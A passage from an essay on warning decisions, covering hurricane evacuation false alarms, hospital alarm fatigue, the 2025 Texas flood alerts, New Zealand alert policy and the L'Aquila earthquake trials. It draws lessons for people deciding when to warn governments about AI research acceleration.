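Evidence from later evacuations is suggestive at best. Hurricane Dorian in 2019 was the fourth storm in four years that some people in the Southeast had to flee, according to Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019). SCETV, South Carolina's public broadcaster, reported an official estimate that between 15% and 40% of residents had left the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach. That looks low beside the figures for 1996, but forecasters expected Dorian's center to stay offshore, so even people without evacuation fatigue had a good reason to stay.

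Hurricane Milton struck Florida's Gulf coast in October 2024, about two weeks after a storm surge from Hurricane Helene had flooded much of it. By Dillon's account, people who had just seen that damage should have been readier to leave. WUSF's *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (2025) describes a survey in which University of South Florida researchers asked residents affected by both storms what influenced their decisions. The researchers will have the same difficulty as Dow and Cutter, because Milton was exceptionally strong over the Gulf and earlier research found that people decide mostly by a hurricane's wind category. Experts interviewed in Melendez's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026) think that repeated storms lead some Floridians to stop paying attention to warnings. They may well be right, but the number of people affected is still uncertain.

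### Why most evacuations turn out to be unneeded

Officials could avoid most unneeded evacuations by waiting until the forecast was nearly certain, but that could leave too little time to empty the coast. In the worst case, with many tourists, a slow response and a major hurricane, it takes 29 hours to clear the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach and 35 hours for the Charleston region, according to The Conversation. Everyone has to be out before the first tropical-storm-force winds arrive, which is well before the center of the storm. Officials also need time to decide and to spread the word, so they may have to commit to an evacuation about two days ahead.

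A hypothetical example shows how this affects the false alarm ratio. A town sits in the middle of 1,000 miles of straight coast, and 1,000 storms come ashore, one per mile. A storm hits the town if it lands within 50 miles on either side, so 100 storms hit it. Officials insist on evacuating before at least 90 of those 100. Forecast errors follow a bell curve and shrink as the storm approaches. The table gives the distance from the town within which officials must treat a forecast landfall as a threat, and the results of using it.

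| Hours before landfall | Standard deviation of forecast error | Evacuate if forecast landfall is within | Evacuations ordered | Unneeded | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 150 miles | 251 miles | 502 | 412 | 82% |
| 48 | 100 miles | 171 miles | 342 | 252 | 74% |
| 24 | 50 miles | 95 miles | 190 | 100 | 53% |

The bottom row is the most accurate, but a town that takes 35 hours to clear can't use it. It has to decide at 48 hours or earlier, and about three in four evacuations will be unnecessary even if everyone does their job perfectly.

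Officials could instead tolerate more misses. If they missed 30 strikes rather than 10 at the 48-hour mark, unneeded evacuations would fall from 252 to 146. But 68% of their evacuation orders would still be false alarms, so residents who judged officials by that ratio would hardly notice the improvement, and the town would be unprepared for 20 more storms.

*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) calculates how often evacuations would be false alarms, using a model of storm motion built from the tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. With typical clearance times, officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%. These rates are about as high as the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings.

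One way to reduce one error without increasing the other is to clear the coast faster, so that officials can wait for a later forecast. Regnier estimated that cutting the lead time for decisions from 72 to 48 hours in major population centers would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. That estimate may be too high for today. In *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations*, Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) used cell phone records to study twelve hurricanes and put the cost of evacuating at between $11 million and a little over $120 million per storm. At two such storms a year, evacuations would cost less than $300 million in total. But the researchers left out lodging, and they consider their figures conservative.

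The other way is to improve the forecast. Halving the error at 48 hours would give the town in the table its 53% ratio while residents still had time to leave. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. In a February 2026 revision, they estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. Most of their evidence concerns wind speed, which affects decisions about boarding up buildings and sending in crews as well as evacuation. When forecasters underestimated the wind in a county by 10 meters per second, which can be a difference of two hurricane categories, damage there was about $220 million higher than under a perfect forecast.

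The evacuation costs in Gellman and colleagues' study average about a tenth of the value that economists put on the lives each storm took. This comparison doesn't by itself justify ordering evacuations freely, because it doesn't show how many more people would have died without them, and evacuation can itself be deadly. In 2005 officials in southeast Texas urged people to flee Hurricane Rita. The storm turned away from Houston, but dozens of people died in the evacuation, many of them in the heat or in a bus fire. *Hurricanes Routinely Threaten the Texas Coast* (Bruess 2026) counts it among the worst-executed mass evacuations in American history. A false alarm can therefore do serious harm even if it doesn't make people doubt the next warning.

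Some researchers have also tried to count lost trust as a cost. *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites* (Gulati, Sampson and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for military bases that includes injuries, evacuations and the long-term consequences of forecast errors. According to FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), a skilled forecast saves about $200,000 per storm at a small base and more than $70 million at a large one. A base commander's trust in a forecaster is probably easier to value in dollars than a government's trust in an AI company, because the commander sees many forecasts and can check them all.

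### Waiting while progress compounds

Someone with evidence of AI acceleration faces the same trade-off. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, and a more conclusive study would have taken longer. Each week spent gathering firmer evidence leaves a government one week less to train inspectors, write rules or negotiate with other countries.

Waiting for a better forecast does not speed up a hurricane, so an hour's delay takes about an hour from the time left to evacuate. Delay does more harm when the danger accelerates its own growth. Suppose that AI R&D acceleration stands at a factor of 2, meaning that AI progress is twice as fast as normal, and that a government needs six months to respond after a warning. If the factor stays at 2 and the government starts at once, one normal year's worth of AI progress will occur before the response is in place. If it first waits six months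 for better evidence, the total is two years' worth, and if it waits a full year, three. Now suppose that the factor doubles every six months, from 2 to 4 to 8. The totals for the same three starting times become one, three and seven years' worth.

The two cases are identical for the first six months, so a holder who waits to find out which one is happening suffers the harm of the worse case if it turns out to be the true one. But growth of that kind soon becomes hard to miss, so the extra evidence would arrive quickly. If shortages of computing power hold the factor steady, waiting does much less harm, and the holder avoids giving a false warning of runaway progress.

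The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic show how much harm delay can do when a threat multiplies. In March 2020 British officials argued against an early lockdown, partly because they feared that people would tire of it before infections peaked, when their cooperation would matter most. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who modeled the outbreak, later estimated that locking down one week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives. Harvey reviewed the research on this supposed fatigue and found too little evidence to base a policy on. He thinks the government may have used the idea to justify a delay it wanted for other reasons. A holder who stays silent now to be believed later is relying on a similar assumption, with hardly better evidence.

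A softer, earlier warning may achieve little. Gellman and colleagues found that people responded strongly to mandatory evacuation orders, but could not distinguish the effect of voluntary orders from that of no order at all. A government might make better use of a tentative warning than households do, because it can respond by preparing rather than by leaving home.

Officials deciding whether to order a hurricane evacuation have two estimates that people with evidence about AI lack. The National Hurricane Center updates its forecasts every six hours during a storm, and officials can use decades of past errors to judge roughly how much the next update will help. Engineers have also estimated how long each stretch of coast takes to clear. From these two quantities, an official can work out the latest safe moment to decide. With AI, another six months of data might leave METR's range of estimates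 for the speed-up as wide as before, in which case waiting would not have helped. Nobody has measured how long a government would take to respond, either.

A holder can still ask what she expects to learn by waiting, and when. Delaying a warning for three weeks until a decisive test finishes is very different from delaying it until the evidence is clearer, with no date in mind. Governments could also shorten the lead time they need by drafting rules and training inspectors before any warning comes. A holder could then wait for better evidence at less risk, just as a faster evacuation route lets officials wait for a better forecast.

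## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and public alert systems

An accurate, early warning can still fail if it arrives among too many others. Alarm fatigue is a fall in attention or response caused by the number of alarms, whether true or false. It doesn't require disbelief, unlike the cry-wolf effect, with which people often confuse it. A nurse with alarm fatigue may believe every alarm and still miss an important one.

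In 2010, the press exposed the case of a patient who died at a prestigious American medical center. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The alarms were apparently correct, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

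### A month of alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms across 77 beds and 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

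Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose weak heart signal the software misread, produced 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Errors on this scale could easily produce a cry-wolf effect, but many other alarms were true and did not matter. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, generally needs drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, and only 12 of those episodes lasted that long. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted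 the settings, so the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, mostly for a condition that was not changing.

Drew and colleagues' count of alarms establishes how heavy the load was. They did not time anyone's response, so the study does not show how much the load dulled the nurses' attention.

### Why people stop responding

One mechanism is habituation, in which a repeated signal gradually stops drawing attention. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an interview study of intensive care nurses, one nurse compared it to building up a tolerance. Another described silencing an alarm without checking when it kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Workload also leaves alarms unanswered, because a nurse busy with one patient can't go to another, however seriously she takes the alarm.

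People also tend to match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when they expected a quarter to be true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

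Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike. Suppose that 25 alarms in 100 are true and someone answers 25 at random. She will catch about six of the true ones and make about 19 useless checks. If missing a true alarm is more than four times as bad as making a check, she should answer all 100, and if it is less than four times as bad, she should answer none. Matching never does better than the better of these two strategies. Experienced nurses can often tell which alarms look serious, which can let them do better than any of these strategies.

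Bliss and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of the cry-wolf effect because they varied how often the alarms were true. But a nurse could just as well match her responses to the share of alarms that need action, and then accurate alarms about trivial things would also slow her down.

### Do more alarms slow nurses down?

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a child's condition were accurate, but only 13% called for action. On the general ward, 87% of heart-rate alarms were accurate, but none called for action.

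The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to look in after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this with how many of the child's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. The times below are estimates from their statistical model.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
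| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These differences are large, but fatigue may not explain them. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill each child was. A nurse may also respond slowly to a child's eightieth alarm because she has just been in the room and knows that the child is fine. Because the count combined false alarms with true but unimportant ones, the study can't separate alarm fatigue from the cry-wolf effect.

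The same team's larger study did not find the link. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it covered 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours of video, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the researchers thought nurses were judging how likely each alarm was to be serious. If they judge well, responding slowly to trivial alarms is a sensible use of their time. The evidence that the number of alarms alone slows nurses down is therefore weaker than the fame of alarm fatigue suggests.

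Hospitals have still tried to reduce the number of alarms. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomized trial on eight hospital units for children. On four of them, staff met briefly each day to discuss the children who had set off the most alarms in the previous four hours. They agreed on changes in 62% of these discussions, most often to stop monitoring the child altogether.

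The meetings had no detectable effect on alarms across whole units. The estimate was two fewer alarms per patient per day, well within the margin of error. Staff discussed less than one child per unit per day, too few to change the total. For the children discussed, alarms fell by 97 a day more than for similar children who were not, and none of their later emergency calls resulted from the changes. Staff did not choose these children at random, so this result is less certain than the one for whole units. The trial measured alarms rather than response times, so it can't show whether nurses became more attentive.

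Fewer alarms may not be enough to relieve fatigue. In one study summarized in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), widening the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% cut alarms that needed no action by 43%, without harm to patients. But in a small pilot, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues found that new settings and a training session were not enough to relieve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, 2016).

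### The Texas flood of July 2025

Before dawn on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose by about 30 feet and swept through riverside homes and a girls' summer camp. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reports at least 135 deaths, 117 of them in Kerr County.

The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not go to mobile phones. According to the review, the local Weather Service office put a higher grade on all its flash flood warnings so that every one would reach people's phones, because its area floods so often. People were less likely to miss a warning as a result, but they could learn little from a phone alert about whether this flood would be worse than usual.

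The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* reports that the warning that reached phones at 1:14 a.m. was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020. Nobody had died during the previous eight, three of which had come in the previous six weeks. Some of those eight may well have preceded real flooding on low roads, which would make them true but unimportant to most people who received them. Scripps News reports that the ninth came an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt, near the camp. The Weather Service raised it to the highest level at 4:03 a.m., after people had died.

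Within days, before anyone had investigated, an academic named Avantika Gori suggested to The Texas Tribune that alert fatigue could be part of the problem. The most relevant testimony came later from the county's emergency coordinator, who had been at home sick that night. He told legislators that he sent no alert of his own because the Weather Service had already triggered more than a dozen with similar forecasts. He seems to have thought another alert would add nothing, which is close to a fear of over-alerting but not quite the same. He also said he had seen no clear sign of a catastrophe.

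In a recording described in NewsNation's *'Replace the people that failed us,'* a volunteer firefighter asked the county dispatcher at 4:22 a.m. to send a local alert telling residents to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, used official records to show that the alert went out only after a significant delay. A former county official told NewsNation that the coordinator should have acted the day before, but that is a critic's accusation.

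Alert fatigue may plausibly have contributed to the deaths, but nobody has established that it did, and the inquiries mainly found other failures. The inspector general found that communication broke down between forecasters and county officials. According to Courier Texas, the Legislature's investigators blamed communication lapses between state and local authorities, haphazard planning at the camp and poor instructions to its counselors.

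Officials in neighboring Kendall County were better prepared. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that a state official had told the county's coordinator to watch for heavy rain overnight and to pay attention to RV parks and campgrounds. The coordinator was up at midnight. A specific instruction for that night may have prompted more preparation than repeated general alerts, though two counties are too few to prove it.

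### New Zealand's argument about warning fatigue

New Zealand's emergency agency uses phone alerts only for severe threats that are more than 50% likely and require action soon, because it worries that people would respond less if alerts were more frequent. Under this rule, a 30% chance of a disaster would not justify an alert, however many people it might kill.

On the night of July 30, 2025, the National Emergency Management Agency issued two alerts about a tsunami from an earthquake off Russia, and some phones sounded many more times than that. *Official Information Act request relating to impact analysis and fatigue* (2025) explains the agency's reasoning to a member of the public who had asked about that night. The agency's internal advice treats warning fatigue as another name for the cry-wolf effect and attributes it to false alarms. But the people whose phones kept waking them were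 getting the same alerts repeatedly, and a higher threshold for issuing alerts would not have fixed that. The agency could not say how common the complaints were because it had not counted or analyzed the messages it received afterwards.

The argument resumed in June 2026, when Wellington declared an emergency over forecast ocean swells and hundreds of people evacuated. Damage was limited, and commentators asked whether such overreactions would make people tired of warnings. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, think distrust of institutions is a bigger problem. They cite a mayor who refused to join neighboring councils in declaring an emergency for a cyclone that April and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about declarations. Someone with that view may object to the first alert as much as to the tenth, so sending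 fewer would do little to persuade him. They recommend that officials justify their actions in a public review after each event. That seems sensible, but they offer no evidence that such reviews change how people respond to the next alert.

In both countries people talked about fatigue without measuring it, and the research offers little evidence about it. *A systematic review of the use of mobile alerting*, by Mowbray, Mills and colleagues, found 22 studies of how phone alerts affect behavior and judged much of the data to be poor. When 681 behavioral scientists wrote to the British government asking for its evidence that people would tire of lockdown, the government supplied none, according to Harvey, who signed the letter.

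### Too many accurate notices about AI

Regulators and journalists who follow AI may receive system cards (companies' reports on a model's abilities and risks, published with the model), incident reports and notices that a model has reached a safety threshold. Even if every document is accurate, there can be too many to read. Suppose a government office has three analysts who each work 220 days a year, and assessing a notice takes two days. They can assess 330 notices a year. If 600 arrive, and the analysts can't tell in advance which ones matter, an acceleration warning has a 45% chance of going unexamined, even though nobody has lost trust in its sender.

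This is the workload mechanism, and it probably carries over from hospitals better than habituation does, because reading a report is not much like hearing the same beep again and again. However, an office can ease its workload by hiring more analysts or setting a document aside for later.

The most promising remedy is to reduce the notices that never lead to anything. Officials could review the past year's notices, as the hospital staff did with the patients who had the most alarms, and ask companies to combine the routine ones into a single periodic report. They would have to be cautious, because nobody has the kind of experience with AI acceleration that tells doctors a few seconds of fast heartbeat can usually be left alone. Publishing the routine notices where anyone can look them up would be safer than abolishing them, much as the San Francisco monitors showed most of their alarms as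 silent text.

Ranking warnings helps only if few of them get the top rank. If every company marked every new model as possibly past a threshold, as a precaution, the mark would no longer help officials decide what to read first. The Texas forecasters accepted a similar loss so that all their warnings would reach people's phones. Someone with evidence of acceleration should therefore send it separately from a long system card, and say what they think the government should do and by when.

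Delaying alarms transfers less well from hospitals to AI warnings. Waiting 30 seconds before a monitor sounds would remove most true but harmless tachycardia alarms. A company that waited another six months to see whether an AI speed-up lasted would also send fewer notices, but the government would have six months less to respond.

None of this research measured fatigue among people who read about AI, and perhaps nobody has. An office could start measuring it by recording when each notice arrives, when someone first assesses it and whether any decision follows, then comparing busy months with quiet ones. It would need to account for the notices' importance, since a slow response to a trivial one may be good judgment, as it may have been for the nurses.

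## The L'Aquila earthquake prosecutions

Officials who worry about alarming people too often may go further and try to calm them. Italian officials did so in the spring of 2009 in L'Aquila, a mountain city northeast of Rome. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city. A court convicted six experts and one government official of manslaughter, on the charge that they had falsely reassured the public, partly to counter somebody else's false alarm. Higher courts later cleared the experts, and none of the seven went to prison over the case. It became famous, wrongly, as the one in which Italy jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

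False reassurance is telling people they are safe, or safer than they fear, when the evidence does not support it. It can do more harm than a missed warning because it may persuade people to give up the usual precautions they would have taken if officials had said nothing.

### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Small earthquakes began in the area in December 2008. *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), an article on the legal side of the case, reports about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. People felt many of them, and some schools evacuated.

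Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, made residents more anxious. He measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and believed he could predict earthquakes from changes in its level. After the disaster, Italy's Civil Protection Department asked ten earthquake scientists from nine countries to review the state of forecasting. In their final report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), they count at least two of Giuliani's predictions, those of February 17 and March 30, as false alarms. They found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the April 6 earthquake. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict earthquakes from radon, so even if the March 30 prediction is considered premature because a large earthquake came a week later, he would have been right by luck.

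The strongest shock so far, of magnitude 4.1, also came on March 30. The regional civil protection office announced the same day that it expected no further shocks, which nobody could have known. The national department now had to deal with a frightened city and two unfounded forecasts. It called members of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on disasters, to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day. According to Jordan and colleagues, they concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". This was correct, but small earthquakes can be a reason for caution even if they are not a sure sign of a larger one.

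Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said in a television interview that the scientific community had told him "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting and that it aired afterwards, so viewers could easily have taken his words for the experts' conclusion. Crispi notes that De Bernardinis did not correct his statement at the press conference after the meeting.

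A burst of small earthquakes makes a large one somewhat more likely, because earthquakes tend to trigger other earthquakes. Small shocks also release too little energy to make a large one less likely. It would take roughly 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3.

By custom, many families in L'Aquila left the house after a strong shock in case a stronger one followed. One shock came late on the evening of April 5 and another soon after midnight. Both were weaker than the one on March 30, which seemed to fit what De Bernardinis had said. Some people who would once have gone outside went back to bed, and the magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m.

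### What scientists could have told residents

Jordan and colleagues distinguish predictions from forecasts. A prediction is a claim that an earthquake of a certain size will or will not happen in a given place and period, while a forecast gives the probability that it will. They reviewed research on radon, groundwater, electrical signals and strange animal behavior, and found that none of it had produced a successful method of short-term prediction. Forecasting is possible, though, because earthquakes cluster in time and space. The probability of a large earthquake can rise by orders of magnitude during a cluster, but typically remains below 1% per day.

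The chance of a destructive earthquake can rise a hundredfold and still be low. In a hypothetical city struck by one every 300 years on average, the chance on an ordinary day is about 1 in 110,000. *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022) notes that the short-term probability can rise more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise would bring the city's daily chance to about 1 in 1,100. If officials evacuated the city for a week whenever the chance reached that level, about 156 of every 157 evacuations would be false alarms.

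A rough calculation from general earthquake statistics gives a similar result. After any shock, the chance that a larger one will follow is typically a few percent, according to Gulia (2016). Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If the chance of a larger earthquake after the March 30 shock was 5%, the chance of one at least two magnitudes larger was about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

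*When are mitigation actions warranted* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010) combined such probabilities with estimates of damage and the costs and benefits of acting, using L'Aquila as its case. It found that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and recommended that future measures target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. Evacuation is rarely cost-effective partly because most people survive even a destructive earthquake. Deaths around L'Aquila were less than half a percent of the number of people who had to leave their homes. If the daily chance of such an earthquake was 1 in 1,100, an average resident's risk of dying on a given day would have been about 4 in a million, and many times higher for someone in a badly built apartment block.

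These scientists had some ties to the case. The head of the Civil Protection Department appointed Jordan's commission, and Marzocchi, who worked on both studies, was chief scientist at the national geophysics institute, whose president was one of the seven defendants. However, the finding that short-term probabilities stay low is based on earthquake records from many countries, so these ties are unlikely to have produced it.

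The finding also doesn't show that the residents' custom was foolish. Evacuating a city is very expensive, while a family that spends a few hours in its car loses only some sleep. The custom offered limited protection, since almost three hours passed between the last strong shock and the destructive one, and some families would have gone back inside by then. But officials had no good reason to discourage it. They could have said that a destructive earthquake was unlikely but couldn't be ruled out, that the risk was higher than usual, and that people who normally went outside after a strong shock should keep doing so.

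Azarbakht and Douglas point out that the commission had no working system for calculating the current probability of an earthquake, so its members could not have given residents a reliable figure. This does not excuse De Bernardinis, who claimed knowledge that no one had.

### The conviction of 2012

The prosecution had to show that the seven defendants had been negligent and that their negligence had caused deaths. It argued that residents already had a sensible precaution and that the state had talked them out of it to keep them calm. Guido Fioravanti, who lost both parents, was among those who made this argument. In remarks quoted by IBTimes UK, he said that on other occasions they would have fled, but that night they remembered what the commission had said and stayed.

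A wiretapped phone call supported the prosecution's account. According to Eos, it implicated Guido Bertolaso, De Bernardinis's superior, in introducing the idea of the energy discharge and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. A court later acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial.

On October 22, 2012, Judge Marco Billi, sitting alone, convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths. He sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that he also barred them permanently from public service and awarded €7.8 million in compensation to victims' families and the city.

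Billi's written reasons run to 943 pages. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* sets out the argument in English. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. But the law required commission members to assess risk and give the public clear and complete information, and he held that they had done neither properly. He reasoned that if science cannot predict earthquakes, it cannot predict their absence either. He added that the defendants would not have been liable for expressing the same opinions at a scientific event, because they would not have been speaking as the state's advisers.

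He also faulted them for ignoring earlier research. Science Chronicle (2016) gives the example of a 1995 paper stating that a major earthquake was certain to strike L'Aquila by 2015. Even if that forecast was right, about six years remained, so the average chance on any one day was only about 1 in 2,000. The paper therefore gave little reason to expect an earthquake that week, but it did contradict anyone who told residents there was no danger.

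Billi tried to connect the reassurance to the deaths by asking each victim's relatives and friends how the victim had behaved in earlier tremors, whether the victim had heard the meeting's conclusions, and whether the victim's habits had changed afterwards. For some victims he found no link. One elderly woman could not have spent the night outdoors. She used to sleep near the door during tremors, but her roof collapsed too quickly for that to have saved her.

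This was a careful approach to a question that statistics could not settle, but the evidence was weaker than the method. The witnesses were describing, with hindsight, the thoughts of people who had died. There had also been more than 200 tremors in the region in three months. Some residents may have grown tired of standing in the cold, as alarm fatigue would predict, and others may have stopped heeding warnings after Giuliani's false alarms. Relatives could say that a victim's habits had changed after March 31, but they could not be sure why.

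### Why the appeal court acquitted the six experts

The verdict shocked scientists abroad. About 5,000 of them had signed an open letter calling the charges unfounded, according to Physics World's *Guilty verdict for Italian earthquake scientists*. Many news reports described the offense as a failed prediction, and that description persisted. Mackinnon (2014) opened *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* by saying that the seven had faced jail for failing to predict the earthquake, but correctly reported in the next sentence that the court had found they negligently played down the risk.

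The defendants had better arguments than the claim that earthquakes cannot be predicted. Giulio Selvaggi, who had directed the national earthquake center, said he had shown the meeting a map that put L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. Enzo Boschi, then head of the geophysics institute, had spent years telling Italians how prone their country was to earthquakes. In remarks to an Italian news agency reported by UPI (2013), he asked what the experts would have gained by suddenly denying it. The experts' lawyers said that the scientific opinions were correct and that their clients were not responsible for De Bernardinis's interview. They also argued that residents had freely chosen to stay indoors, which broke any causal link.

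Legal scholars also criticized Billi's reasoning. Scotti asked how anyone could predict the risk of an earthquake without being able to predict the earthquake, but forecasters do this whenever they give a probability. Crispi reports the more damaging criticism that Billi appointed no independent experts to establish what a proper assessment on March 31 would have concluded, so he could not show that the scientists' assessment was wrong. If a better assessment had also put the chance well below 1% a day, it is hard to know how residents would have responded. In the icy roads experiment, low percentages sometimes discouraged people from taking a worthwhile precaution.

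On November 10, 2014, three appeal judges acquitted the six experts. They ruled that the gathering had not been an official meeting of the commission, so they examined what each expert had said instead of holding them jointly responsible. Crispi reports that they found no evidence that a different assessment of the tremors had been possible, and nothing reassuring in the scientists' opinions about short-term prediction. The duty to inform the public belonged to the Civil Protection Department.

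The judges convicted the remaining defendant, De Bernardinis, over 13 deaths, cleared him over 16, and cut his sentence to a suspended two years. Billi had accepted a theory of social influence that an anthropologist offered for the prosecution. The judges rejected it because nobody had properly tested it. They relied instead on the everyday observation that people give weight to what public authorities tell them about a danger, especially when the authorities cite science. For each victim, they then looked for evidence that the person had usually gone outside after tremors, had heard De Bernardinis's words and had changed their behavior because of them.

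The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed the six acquittals and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction on November 20, 2015. It agreed that a person can cause a death by influencing someone else's decision, and that a free choice to stay indoors did not automatically excuse the official whose words had prompted it. But prosecutors had to prove that the official's words had influenced the decision in the particular case, and could not rely only on the general observation that people tend to believe officials.

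In Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, Lucy Jones, an American government seismologist, called the appeal outcome appropriate but added that scientists must take responsibility for how others communicate their findings. Romolo Como, the chief prosecutor at the appeal, thought it "simplistic" to blame only De Bernardinis and his department for the public communication. The appeal court's account of the science is more convincing, and it would be unjust to punish experts for statements they did not make. Como still had a point, because an official's reassurance is more believable when well-known scientists have just met in the same city. Experts in that position may owe the public a prompt correction, even if failing to give one is not a crime.

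### What happened to the families and to later warnings

The acquittals also affected the compensation. In spring 2015, before the Court of Cassation had ruled, the Civil Protection Department demanded that some families repay their compensation within 30 days, with interest and legal costs, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *L'Aquila, Protezione Civile a terremotati*.

In October 2022 a civil judge, Monica Croci, ruled on the collapse of a six-story apartment building in Via Campo di Fossa. She held the builder and others liable but reduced the compensation because she considered the victims 30% to blame. She called it careless to go to sleep there after the two shocks that night (L'Indipendente, *Terremoto dell'Aquila, per il giudice le vittime sono morte al 30%*, 2022). Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose daughter Ilaria died in the building, told the news agency ANSA that the opposite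 was true. She said the young people went to bed because they had heard that more small shocks meant more energy released (quoted in VelvetMag, 2022).

In July 2024, an appeal court issued an even harsher ruling, confirming that the families of seven students who died in another building would receive nothing because the students had been careless to stay inside. The families also had to pay the legal costs, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024). The criminal courts had held that an official wrongly persuaded some residents to stay indoors, while the civil courts blamed other residents for staying. These rulings do not strictly contradict each other, since they concerned different victims and the criminal courts required proof for each one.

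Billi's verdict may also have made officials quicker to raise the alarm. In early 2013, they told people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany to leave their homes because of a possible earthquake. Hospitals and care homes emptied and families slept in cars and schools, but no destructive earthquake came. Franco Gabrielli, by then head of civil protection, called such alarmism the "poisoned fruit" of the L'Aquila sentence, according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*. He had an interest in blaming the court, and one evacuation cannot establish a trend. But officials had just seen seven people convicted for being too reassuring, which gave them an obvious reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed warning.

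### Answering a false alarm about AI without promising safety

Giuliani's false alarms helped to provoke a reassurance that went further than the evidence, and so may have done harm unrelated to the cry-wolf effect. It was true that radon cannot predict earthquakes, and saying so was enough to answer him, but it did not support the separate claim that there was no danger.

Someone with evidence about AI could make the same mistake. Suppose a person announces, based on a leaked chart, that an AI company has lost control of recursive self-improvement. A company scientist who knows the chart doesn't show this can say so. But she needs further evidence to add that AI is not speeding up research in any worrying way. She may be tempted to add it because officials and investors want to hear that everything is fine, and criticizing the chart alone won't calm them.

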